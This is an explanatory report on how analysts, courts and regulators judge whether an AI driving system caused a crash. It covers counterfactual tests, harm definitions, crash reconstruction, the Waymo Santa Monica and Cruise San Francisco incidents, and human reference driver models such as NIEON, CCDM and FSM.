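# Deciding whether AI caused an incident when human performance in the same situation is unknown

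## What does it mean to say that an AI system caused an incident?

Regulators, courts and the people who keep databases of artificial intelligence (AI) incidents have to decide what part an AI system played in a crash, a deleted database or some other harm. Their judgment usually rests on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one thing had been different, such as a human driving the car or the software making another decision. Automated driving has the most developed methods for making these comparisons, and a single crash is enough to show how much the conclusion depends on which comparison one picks.

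At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a car operated by the robotaxi company Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Nobody was in the car, which had an automated driving system (hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, moved toward its front and crossed quickly through the gap between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked, but the area near its right headlight hit her. She reported minor injuries. The speed limit at that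 spot was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet back.

### The but-for test

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Many factors pass this test. The US Ninth Circuit's *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined* (2022), a model jury instruction, gives the example of a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Both failures are but-for causes, and neither has to be the main one. In Santa Monica, the but-for causes would include the Suburban, the girl's choice of where to cross, and the passenger whom the car had just dropped off by the school. People shorten such lists by looking for what was abnormal. The legal philosopher John Gardner gives an example in *Causation in the Law*: nobody cites the oxygen in a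 room as a cause of a fire unless the room was supposed to be free of it.

Applying the test to the car's own conduct raises a different difficulty, because one has to replace that conduct with something else. Michael Moore asks, "What are we to replace it with?" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022), in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, use the example of a dropped water glass. If you had not dropped it, it would have stayed whole if you had kept hold of it but shattered if you had thrown it at the wall. Whether it would have shattered therefore has no definite answer until someone names the alternative. They add that choosing the alternative requires a prior view of how the person ought to have behaved. The law of negligence has such a view built in, because courts compare what the defendant did with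 what would have happened without the negligence, not with a world in which the defendant did nothing. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann are writing about discrimination law, but the point also applies to machines.

### Three alternatives, one crash

People who argue about whether an AI system caused an incident often have different alternatives in mind.

| Alternative | What changes | What stays as it was | What the answer bears on |
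|---|---|---|---|
| A human replaces the AI | The driver or operator | The surroundings, and everything up to the moment of takeover | Whether using AI in place of a person made a difference |
| The same AI behaves correctly | The conduct that fell short of some standard | The AI and its surroundings | Whether a mistake by the AI made a difference |
| The hazard is removed | The part of the surroundings blamed for making harm possible | The AI and its task | Whether the harm depended on that hazard |

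Waymo compared its car with a model of a fully attentive human driver. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting a girl, whereas the modeled driver would have hit her at about 14 mph in the same situation. If those figures are right, the collision would have happened with either driver, so having an AI in charge was not a but-for cause of it, though it did make the impact less severe. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 14 mph has more than five times as much as the same car at 6 mph. The trade publication The Robot Report noted that the figure for the human driver was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

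The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), looked at how the car itself should have behaved. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation five days after the crash, concerns whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children about. If appropriate caution meant holding 15 mph until the car had passed the queue, a rough calculation from the published speeds suggests that the car would have stopped just short of her. Equal braking over an equal distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduced it by 253 (289 minus 36), which is more than the square of 15, 225. On this comparison, the extra 2 mph was a but-for cause of the collision. If correct behavior only meant obeying the limit in force at that spot, 17 mph was correct and there is no error to remove.

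That calculation keeps the girl at the same distance ahead when braking begins. Without this condition, the speed comparison would be misleading, because a slower car would not yet have reached her and a much faster one would already have passed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a court case with the same problem, in which a tree fell on a speeding train. Any other speed, legal or not, would have spared the train. Some courts therefore ask whether the negligent aspect of the conduct was necessary to the harm, and in that case speeding as such arguably was not.

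*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a hazard caused an incident by removing the hazard. It covers incidents involving AI agents, programs in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Each reported incident is rebuilt with the hazard, such as a test suite connected to a company's live database, and again without it, with everything else the same. If the harm occurs more often with the hazard, the report was right to blame it, at least for the model tested. The same comparison for the Santa Monica incident would remove the Suburban. The girl would probably have come into view sooner, and the car, which shed most of its speed in the distance it had, would very likely have stopped. If so, the blocked view was also a but-for cause. The comparison doesn't settle whether a good driver should have been ready for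 a child behind the Suburban.

So the AI's presence made no difference to whether there was a collision, but its speed may have made a difference, and the parked vehicle blocking the view probably did. These conclusions are consistent.

### Unavoidable for whom?

A crash is unavoidable only for a driver with particular abilities and information who has already made certain choices, even when a model shows that an attentive human would also have crashed. Waymo's modeled human is fully attentive but loses speed more slowly than the car. A driver who knew the street might have expected children between the stopped vehicles, and reaction time does not capture that knowledge. The prior choices matter most here. "In this same situation" puts the human in the car's position at the car's speed, which leaves out anything a person might have done a few seconds earlier, such as slowing down beside the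 queue. The comparison therefore understates what a human could have done if the person would have slowed down, and overstates it if the person would have driven at the 25-mph limit. Anyone who builds a reference driver model, a computer model of how a specified kind of human driver would respond in a conflict, has to specify the driver's abilities, information and prior choices in advance.

### When two causes would each have been enough

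The but-for test also fails in cases of overdetermination, where each of two or more causes would have been enough alone. Suppose two arsonists independently light fires, each large enough to destroy a house, and the fires reach it together. If either fire were removed, the other would still destroy the house, so the test counts neither as a cause. Courts reject this result because, as Gardner explains, it would mean that nobody and nothing caused the house to burn down. A common repair is the NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set), which counts a fire as a cause if it belongs to some set of conditions that was enough to burn the house and would not have been enough without that fire. Both fires count as causes under this test. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing harms in systems of several AI agents, adopts the NESS test as its legal standard.

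Suppose two fires are heading toward a house, and the first to arrive burns it down. That fire caused the loss, even though the other would have destroyed the house anyway. Philosophers call this preemption. The argument that a human driver would also have hit the girl is even weaker, because the second fire was on its way and no human driver was. The Waymo car hit her, and a hypothetical human driver can't show that it didn't cause her injuries. The comparison with a human is useful for judging whether putting an AI in the driver's place left her worse off.

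Failures to act are harder to deal with than actions. If an automated car's software misses a pedestrian on a day when a mechanic has forgotten to reconnect the brakes, either failure is enough to cause the collision. When two actions are each sufficient to cause a harm, the law holds both parties liable, but when two omissions are each sufficient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, courts mostly hold neither party liable, even where each had a duty to act. Failing to detect something or failing to brake is a typical way for an AI system to go wrong, so this gap in liability could matter a good deal.

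### Cause, fault and liability

The statement that an AI system "caused" an incident can be a claim about cause, fault, or liability. Cause is whether the system's conduct made a difference to the outcome, fault is whether that conduct fell below the standard that applied to it, and liability is who has to pay or face some other legal consequence. An incident can easily involve one of these without another.

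A motorist looking at a phone is at fault, but the phone makes no difference if a child runs out too close for any driver to stop. In many legal systems, as Gardner explains, the injured person has to show that the motorist's negligence caused the injury, not just that she was negligent when she caused it. A car can also cause an injury without being driven badly. Some people are liable for harm they did nothing to cause, such as employers for what their employees do, or owners for what an animal or a machine does. Someone can also contribute to a harm without being liable for it. Gardner describes a stabbed man who drowns when a bridge collapses under his ambulance. He would not have been on the bridge if he had not been stabbed, but the attacker is unlikely to be legally responsible for the drowning. Lawyers discuss such limits on liability under the term "proximate cause".

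### Harm measured against a default

Saying that a system caused *harm* brings in one more comparison, because harm implies that someone ended up worse off than they should have been. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, make this explicit. They give every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and choose a default utility *d*, the level against which to judge the outcome. An action *x* that led to outcome *o* harms a person if it meets two conditions:

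- **H1:** the utility of *o* is below *d*.
- **H2:** for some alternative action *x′*, doing *x* rather than *x′* caused *o* rather than a better outcome *o′*.

The definition of "strict" harm adds H3, which requires that *x′* would not in fact have led to anything worse than *o*. H2 and H3 can give different results because the definition uses a wider notion of cause than the but-for test. This notion lets one change the action while holding some other facts at their actual values, which is how the definition handles preemption.

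The paper's main example is an automated car that is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car on a highway. The system is designed to give the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. No injury has utility 1, hitting the fence 0.5, and hitting the stationary car 0. The manufacturer's model has two options, doing nothing or steering into the fence. Bob did not hit the stationary car, and if we hold that fact fixed while removing the swerve, he is unhurt. With no injury as the default, the car therefore harmed him. But doing nothing would actually have led to the worse crash, so the harm was not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Bob's model adds a third option, alerting him. He believes that he could have swerved around the stationary car, and if he is right, the automated car strictly harmed him. The mathematics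 cannot determine whether he is right, but it does show that the two sides disagree about which options to count and whether Bob could have avoided the crash.

The choice of default can decide a case even when both sides agree on the facts. Beckers and his co-authors describe a patient who dies after an AI system misses an operable tumor. Both sides accept that a human would probably have found it. The family compares the death with what would have followed from that human diagnosis. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate overall, and that the fair comparison is with what could have happened under the policy of using it. In Santa Monica, if the default is a child who crosses unhurt, the actual outcome is worse than the default and H1 holds. If the default is the 14-mph impact from Waymo's model, the actual outcome is better than the default, so the car did no harm, regardless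 of what else it could have done. Beckers and his co-authors offer no general rule for choosing a default and regard that freedom as a merit. Having to choose one does at least force people to state which person, model or rate they are judging the AI against.

In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson prefer to define harm relative to a default action rather than a default utility. They argue that the default-utility definition finds harm where there is none, as in the case of a drowning soldier, where an action causes a bad outcome but intuitively isn't harmful. Beckers and colleagues give a strong counterexample to the default-action definition. A doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor does not count as having done harm. The same problem arises for an AI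 system if its approved behavior is the default, because the system can then never count as doing harm while it works as designed.

### The outcome that nobody saw

Bob's claim about his own driving is hard to check for the same reason as Waymo's 14 mph figure. The automated system was driving, so the cameras on the car and at the school recorded what it did, and no recording exists of a person handling the same few seconds. Nobody can make one afterwards, because a driver in a re-enactment would expect the girl to step out. But one can at least run the software again with the speed or the hazard changed.

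Courts also face this problem in cases that don't involve AI. In one that Moore discusses, a crewman fell from a tug that lacked a life preserver, and drowned. Whether a life preserver would have saved him depends on whether anyone would have thought to use it, and whether they would have thrown it in time and far enough. An estimate of what a human would have done always has to come from outside the incident. It can come from a driver model, as Waymo's did, or from crash rates over many miles of human driving. Crash rates can support at most a probability of causation, which is the chance that a harm that occurred would not have occurred without the factor in question.

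## How is a crash reconstructed and replayed with a different driver?

To replay a crash with a different driver, an analyst first has to work out where each road user was, how fast each was moving and when each began to react. This is called accident reconstruction, a discipline that developed mainly to help courts. The analyst can then simulate the crash on a computer, change the driver and rerun the last few seconds to see whether the collision still happens.

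### From marks on the road to speeds

The evidence varies widely from crash to crash. For an ordinary collision, there may be a police report, a scene diagram, photographs, witness statements and marks on the road. Many cars also have an event data recorder, which saves speed and braking data for the few seconds before an impact. An automated car records far more, because its cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) track its surroundings as it drives. But the positions and speeds of other road users in its logs are the system's own estimates, and they may be wrong in the details that mattered in the crash.

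Where there is no recording, investigators have to calculate speeds using physics. A car that skids to a stop over a distance *s* with a constant deceleration *a* started at a speed of √(2*as*). The distance is easy to measure, but *a* depends on the tires and the road. Davis (2013), in *Using Bayesian Networks to Identify the Causal Effect of Speeding*, allows for decelerations from 0.45 *g* on worn asphalt to 1.0 *g* on new concrete, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 20-meter skid, the starting speed would be about 48 km/h at the low value and 71 km/h at the high one. On a street with a 60 km/h limit, the driver could therefore have been within the limit or well over it.

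The speed at impact also depends on the distance *x* at which the driver noticed the pedestrian and the time *t* before the brakes came on. A car with starting speed *v* covers a distance *vt* before it begins to slow, brakes over whatever distance is left, and hits the pedestrian at a speed of

√(*v*² − 2*a*(*x* − *vt*))

unless it stops first. Other evidence narrows down the unknowns. Davis used 55 crash tests with dummies to relate impact speed to how far a car throws a pedestrian, and the severity of the injuries gives a rougher indication.

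### Carrying the error forward

Davis gives each unknown a range, such as 0.5 to 2.5 seconds for the reaction time, where many reconstructions use one typical value. He also allows for an error of about 10% in the measured skid marks. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of speed, distance, reaction time and friction that fit the evidence. To test whether speeding caused the collision, it resets the speed to the limit in each combination and keeps the other values the same. The share of combinations in which the car now stops in time is the probability of causation.

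Davis tried this on eight collisions with pedestrians on roads with a 60 km/h limit. The probability that the car would have stopped in time at the limit ranged from 3% to 76%, and the eight probabilities add up to 3.8 prevented collisions. Two conventional reconstructions of the same crashes, each using fixed values, gave different totals for the collisions that obeying the limit would have prevented, three and one. For one of the crashes where the two reconstructions differed, Davis calculated a probability of 63%, which represents the evidence more fairly than a yes or a no.

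### Putting another driver in the car

A formula is enough to work out the effect of changing a car's speed, but changing the driver requires a simulation because a new driver makes new decisions all the way to the conflict. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) tested Waymo's software in simulations of fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. The researchers all worked at Waymo, but an outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the results or what for.

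Arizona's records listed 107 fatal crashes. Documents were available for 92, but one of those happened on a road that had since changed too much. The researchers considered only the first two parties in each of the remaining 91 crashes, 166 in all. They excluded 56 because Waymo's software could not sensibly replace them, including pedestrians, motorcyclists and drivers of heavy vehicles. They excluded another 19 because Waymo had no usable map of the route or the speed limit was above 45 mph. This left 91 vehicles in 72 crashes. Each was either the initiator, whose unexpected action created the conflict, or the responder, who had to react, and neither role implies fault. The software replaced the initiator in 52 simulations and the responder in 39.

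Timing is awkward in a replay like this. Suppose the original driver was going 20 mph over the limit. Waymo's software obeys the limit, so if it set off from the same place at the same moment, it would reach the intersection late and miss the other vehicle by luck, as in the case of the train and the falling tree. Scanlon and colleagues therefore aligned each simulation so that the two parties would still meet:

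1. They took the original vehicle's path and speed before any evasive action and extended them as if the other party were not there.
2. They found where and when the two paths would cross.
3. They timed the software's trip so that, with the road clear, it would reach that place at that moment.
4. They started it far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other party, then put the other party in and let the software drive.

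In the simulations, the other party kept to its course even if the real person had braked or swerved. The researchers ran each simulation five times and counted the worst result.

Because of this alignment, the simulations test how the software would handle a given conflict once it had begun. They can't establish whether the crash would have happened if the software had been driving that day, since a car that kept to the speed limit might have been somewhere else at the time.

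### What the Chandler replays found

As the initiator, the software avoided all 52 collisions. As the responder, it avoided 32 of 39 (82%), made four less severe (10%) and left three unchanged (8%). In all three unchanged crashes, someone hit the car from behind, once while it was waiting at a red light. The four milder collisions all involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path. The impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph in one of them but only from 43 to 35 mph in another.

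The perfect score for initiators follows almost directly from how the software works. The human initiators had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without a big enough gap, and software that reliably stops at red lights and stays in its lane doesn't create those conflicts. The software may create other conflicts that a human wouldn't, but, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge, a collection of human crashes contains no examples of them.

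The responder results are more informative, although they compare the software with drivers who failed to avoid a fatal crash. The sample excludes drivers who met a similar conflict and braked in time, so the 82% doesn't show that the software would do better than a typical human. In 20 of the 32 crashes that the software avoided as the responder, it didn't need to brake or steer hard. The original drivers may not have been paying attention or, as the researchers also mention, the reconstructions may have been inaccurate. The reconstructions also left out most of the surrounding traffic, which could have blocked the view.

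The Chandler study starts with a human driver's crash and replaces the driver with software. Judging an AI's crash requires replacing the AI with a model of a human driver.

### What would everyone else have done?

The behavior of the other people is usually the weakest part of a replay. The simplest choice is to play back their recorded movements, which works as long as the new driver does roughly what the old one did. If the new driver slows down, a recorded driver behind won't brake as a real one would, and will hit the back of the car.

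A collision in a replay may only mean that nobody in it could react. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) took 2,636 scenes from real driving, changed the automated car's path and played back everyone else's recorded movements. The car collided with someone in 83% of the scenes. The researchers had chosen scenes in which the others would have to react, so collisions will be less common in replays generally.

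The direction of the error depends on the new driver's role. If the new driver creates the conflict, a fixed path makes the outcome look worse than it would have been, because the other road user never reacts. If the new driver is responding to someone else's mistake, a fixed path usually makes the test harder, since real people often brake at the last moment. But it can also hide how the original driver's conduct affected the other person's decisions. Someone who turns left in front of a speeding car may have misjudged its speed, and might have waited for a car doing the limit. Scanlon and colleagues accept that some initiators' decisions may have depended on the responder's behavior.

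Some simulations still move the other vehicle along a fixed path, as *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) does. The alternative is to simulate road users who react. In *Apollo World* (2026), a simulator from the Chinese company Baidu, each road user has a destination and adjusts to the automated car and to the others. Baidu trained these simulated road users to imitate recorded traffic, then penalized them heavily for collisions. A backup planner also takes over when a predicted movement fails a check, for instance because it would end in a collision. Avoiding collisions this way probably makes the simulator more useful for training, but it is a drawback when investigating what caused a crash. If the simulated road users avoid collisions better than the real person would have, a replay could clear a driver who caused the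 crash.

### A range of outcomes instead of one

A single replay produces a crash or no crash, even when a slightly faster reaction would have changed the result. Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues at the automated-driving company Nuro replace this result with a distribution in *Fractional Collisions* (2025). They identify the initiator and the responder, then the earliest moment the responder could have noticed the conflict. From there they simulate many possible human reactions, with different reaction times and braking, and weight each outcome by how likely that reaction is. In their example, a cyclist rides past a stop line into the path of a car. The driver injures the cyclist in 20% of the weighted outcomes, causes only property damage in 30% and avoids a collision in 50%. The conflict therefore counts as half a collision, and analysts can add up such fractions over many miles.

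The modeled human can also replace the other road user. In one simulation, Nuro's car turned right into traffic and then stopped in the lane without a good reason. The vehicle behind was replayed from a recording and could not react, but 91.5% of modeled drivers in its place would have avoided hitting Nuro's car.

The modeled human can also replace the AI. In another simulation, a vehicle changed lanes into Nuro's car at 35 mph. The car slowed and moved aside but still collided. If the model is right, a human driver of the kind it represents would have had a 56% chance of avoiding the collision. Replays like this can mislead, because the simulated car was no longer where the original car had been. The other vehicle repeated its recorded lane change right beside the simulated car, which a real driver might not have done.

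To check the method, Roy-Singh and colleagues applied it to 82 scenes from a study of everyday driving, 17 of them collisions and 65 near misses. It predicted 17.15 collisions, while a model in which nobody reacts predicted 34. The close match is less impressive because the researchers had picked the scenes to represent the expected range of drivers. Of the predicted collisions, 12.6 were in scenes that had ended in one and 4.6 were in near misses. Some of this mismatch is to be expected, since people who crash will often have reacted worse than average, and people who narrowly escape will often have reacted better. In a second set of scenes, taken from dashboard cameras and mostly showing crashes, the method predicted 79 collisions when there had been 131.

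In 205 scenes from the two sets, the original drivers had 103 collisions, the modeled humans 68 and Nuro's software 26. The original drivers had about four times as many collisions as the software, while the modeled humans had 2.6 times as many. The difference between the original drivers and the modeled humans is probably due in part to the selection effect that also complicates the Chandler results, but the model may also overestimate how well humans drive.

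### The Cruise crash in three phases

Some incidents contain more than one conflict, and a different driver might have changed one part but not another. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

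Cruise (2024) released the main public evidence, a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise had hired both firms, and Stanford CIS (2024), a law-school research center, describes Exponent as known for working with defendants. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), an outside reading by the engineer Philip Koopman, combines the two documents into one timeline. The main events are below, with times measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

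| Time (seconds) | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet from where it will hit her | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders it to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
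| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | It stops | 0 mph |
| +1.83 to +8.8 | It moves forward with her underneath, then stops again | Up to 7.7 mph |

**The Nissan hits the pedestrian.** She had been in the crosswalk for five seconds, and the Nissan's driver, who fled, had not braked. The Cruise car was in the next lane and played no part in this collision. Its software was tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian and predicted paths consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might hit each other. Exponent found that the failure to anticipate that she might end up back in the Cruise car's lane contributed to what followed.

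**The Cruise car hits her.** Exponent calculated that to avoid hitting her, the car had to start braking no later than 0.78 seconds before contact, the moment she landed in its lane. Software that waited for her to land would have had to react instantly, but the car's software took about half a second. Braking a little sooner might have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

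Exponent assumed that a human driver would take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, or 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to an expected one, plus just over a second to stop. It concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too, whether they reacted to the Nissan's impact, her separation from the Nissan or her landing in the lane. The conclusion holds for most of the range of reaction times, but the test is slightly too strict. A braking car takes longer to reach the point of contact, so it doesn't have to stop by the time the original car got there. A driver who took 2 seconds to react to the Nissan's impact would have started braking about 0.9 seconds before contact, just within Exponent's own limit for avoiding the collision. Exponent also suggests that a collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which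 is hard to reconcile with a limit more than two seconds after that impact.

The pedestrian's path is easier to hold fixed here than in most replays, because she could not react to anything once the Nissan had thrown her. As in Santa Monica, the result depends more on whether the human driver takes over at the car's actual speed. In Exponent's replay, the human does. Koopman looks at what happened earlier and points out that the car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. He considers this inconsistent with California's rules on approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. He also objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison, from a highly capable robot to an immature one to a reasonable human.

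**The Cruise car drags her.** The software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of a mislabeled map it didn't recognize this as an acceptable place to stop. Exponent found that an alert and attentive human would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. This finding is much more secure than the one about the second collision because it doesn't depend on fractions of a second. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving again.

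If an attentive human had been driving instead of the software, the second collision would probably still have happened but the dragging would not. Quinn Emanuel's report says that the accident would never have occurred but for the Nissan's driver. That is true of all three phases, but the software could also be a but-for cause of the dragging. In the first days, Cruise concentrated on persuading people that the Nissan was to blame, and it showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging began.

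Dividing the incident into phases does not establish which injuries each phase caused. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permit, said only that the attempt to pull over had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused further injury.

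## Which human driver should the AI be compared with?

Whether a replay clears an AI system depends partly on how capable the human driver is assumed to be. In the Cruise replay, Exponent assumed that a driver would need at least 1.1 seconds to react, and a quicker driver might have avoided hitting the pedestrian. People who make these comparisons usually have one of four kinds of driver in mind.

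| Driver | Where the standard comes from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Data on the whole driving population | The data include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone |
| Attentive and unimpaired | Data on drivers who were watching the road | Nobody drives like this all the time |
| Careful and competent | A judgment about how people ought to drive | Someone has to turn the words into numbers |
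| Best physically possible | The limits of perception, brakes and tires | No human could meet the standard |

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an average response to a conflict from an average crash rate. Someone who always gave the average response would probably crash much less than average, because real drivers are sometimes distracted or drunk. Average crash rates are useful for judging whether replacing human drivers with AI makes the roads safer. They are a poor standard for judging a single crash, because a system could match them while making mistakes that a sober, attentive driver would not.

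Comparing the AI with the best physically possible driver mainly helps identify crashes that no one could have prevented after the conflict began, because even that driver would have crashed. An AI system that falls short of this standard hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

The "careful and competent" driver comes from law and regulation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to such drivers, and UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on highways, refers to a "competent and careful" driver. The phrase describes how people ought to drive, so data on how they do drive can't settle what it requires. It also covers more than emergency reactions. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue that simulated tests concentrate too much on avoiding collisions, so they propose a broader way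 of assessing driving.

### Timing a reaction from the onset of surprise

Waymo's model of an attentive driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". The modeled driver is never sleepy or drunk and always looks at the road ahead. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) acknowledges that no such human driver exists.

In a laboratory, a reaction time starts with a signal such as a sound or a brake light. On a real road there is often no clear moment at which to "start the clock", as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) puts it, because many conflicts develop gradually. NIEON starts it when events begin to depart from what the driver expected. The procedure has four steps:

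1. An analyst writes down what the driver expects at first, for example that the car ahead will keep moving, and the surprising alternative, that it is braking hard.
2. The analyst marks the moment when evidence for the alternative begins to appear and the moment when it has fully built up.
3. A statistical model converts the time between those two moments into a response time. Waymo fitted this model to real crashes and near-crashes.
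4. The modeled driver brakes, and may also swerve. The braking increases by 30 m/s² every second up to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², which takes a little over a quarter of a second.

The modeled driver therefore reacts quickly to a sudden hazard and more slowly to one that develops gradually. According to Waymo, traditional methods predict reactions that are too late when a situation develops quickly and too early when it develops slowly. If that is right, fixed ranges like Exponent's may be too lenient toward an AI system when a hazard appears suddenly.

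The analyst's judgment still matters a good deal. When a child runs out from behind a vehicle, the analyst could mark the start of the surprise as the moment any part of her is visible or the moment it becomes clear she won't stop. A car going 17 mph covers about 2.5 feet in a tenth of a second, so even a small difference in timing can change the speed at impact. The result also depends on what the driver expected. A driver who already suspects children are between the parked cars needs less evidence before braking.

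### NIEON in 16 reconstructed conflicts

Scanlon and colleagues tested NIEON on the same fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, that they had earlier used to test Waymo's software. They used the 16 responder simulations in which the software had needed to brake or steer hard, and NIEON took over from the software once the conflict had begun.

| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
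|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Collisions made less severe | 4 | 5 |
| Collisions not made less severe | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

With NIEON, 16% of the injury risk in the original crashes remained, more than twice the 7% that remained with the software. But the software avoided only two more collisions than NIEON. Both avoided a collision in all seven conflicts involving pedestrians, cyclists or head-on approaches. In the nine conflicts at intersections, the software avoided five collisions and NIEON avoided three.

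The software did better mainly because it reacted sooner. All six of NIEON's collisions involved someone turning left across its path, and in three of them it had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact. If the model is realistic, a fully attentive driver who took over at the same position and speed as NIEON would not have prevented these crashes.

NIEON is a better standard than the drivers who originally crashed, some of whom were drunk and may have been distracted. But the test used one version of each reconstruction and one response time per conflict, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary among attentive people. Waymo's researchers also designed the model and the test.

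A more basic limitation is that NIEON inherits the software's driving before the conflict, including its speed. In one simulation, this made the injury risk with NIEON slightly higher than in the original crash. The human driver in that crash had been traveling just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned across the road. Waymo's software drove at the limit, so NIEON took over at that higher speed and could not slow to below the original impact speed in time.

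Inheriting the software's driving can also make the modeled human look better. An attentive person might not have slowed down as early as the software did in the 20 responder cases that never became urgent, or might have entered some of the 16 conflicts at a higher speed. Scanlon and colleagues say their results apply only to how the software responded after a conflict emerged. They suggest building another reference model for the driving before a conflict.

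### Two regulatory drivers that disagree

UN Regulation 157 requires an automated lane-keeping system to minimize risks at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver could. Its two reference driver models help decide which collisions such a driver could have prevented. They apply to three kinds of conflict: another vehicle cutting in, a vehicle ahead changing lanes and revealing a slower one, and a vehicle ahead braking.

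The Competent and Careful Driver Model (CCDM) uses fixed thresholds. The modeled driver starts to perceive a cut-in when a vehicle in the next lane moves more than 0.375 meters from the center of that lane. It then waits 1.15 seconds, 0.4 to perceive the risk and 0.75 to start braking. After that, it brakes only if the vehicles are less than two seconds from colliding at their current speeds, and it takes another 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7.6 m/s². The regulation gives no source for these values.

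The Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM) predicts whether the two vehicles' paths will conflict and brakes in proportion to the danger. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² when a collision seems imminent.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, 2025) compared both models with people who had narrowly avoided a crash. They used 38 cut-ins from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in everyday driving. They left out distracted drivers, and also left out drivers who had steered to avoid the other vehicle, since the models can only brake. For each near-crash, they removed the driver's braking and kept the car at a constant speed until the model braked. If the driver had not reacted, 24 of the 38 cut-ins would have ended in a collision.

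| | CCDM | FSM |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the human | 27 | 10 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the human | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |

The CCDM collided in three situations where real drivers had avoided a collision. Each time, the other vehicle moved sideways quickly, and the model's fixed delay didn't shorten to match the urgency. The FSM braked too readily, more than two seconds before the human driver in five cases and once for a vehicle two lanes away.

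The sample consists of near-crashes, so it includes only people who reacted in time, which could make the CCDM look worse than it is. This probably explains little of the difference, because only three of the 685 cut-ins from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes. However, many of the other cut-ins were less dangerous than the ones they simulated.

An investigation that compares an AI system with the CCDM might class a crash as unpreventable even though an ordinary attentive driver would have braked in time. The FSM could instead make a crash look preventable when no careful human would have prevented it. Olleja and colleagues explain that a model that brakes at the first slight drift may already have slowed down when the real cut-in comes. They conclude that regulators need better models, tested on both crashes and near-crashes.

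### ReD, Waymo's newer model

In 2026 Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON, which it developed with Delft University of Technology. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) describe and test ReD in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. ReD is based on active inference, a neuroscience theory that living things act to keep surprise low over time. Under this theory, a driver who expects and prefers not to crash looks for actions that make a crash unlikely.

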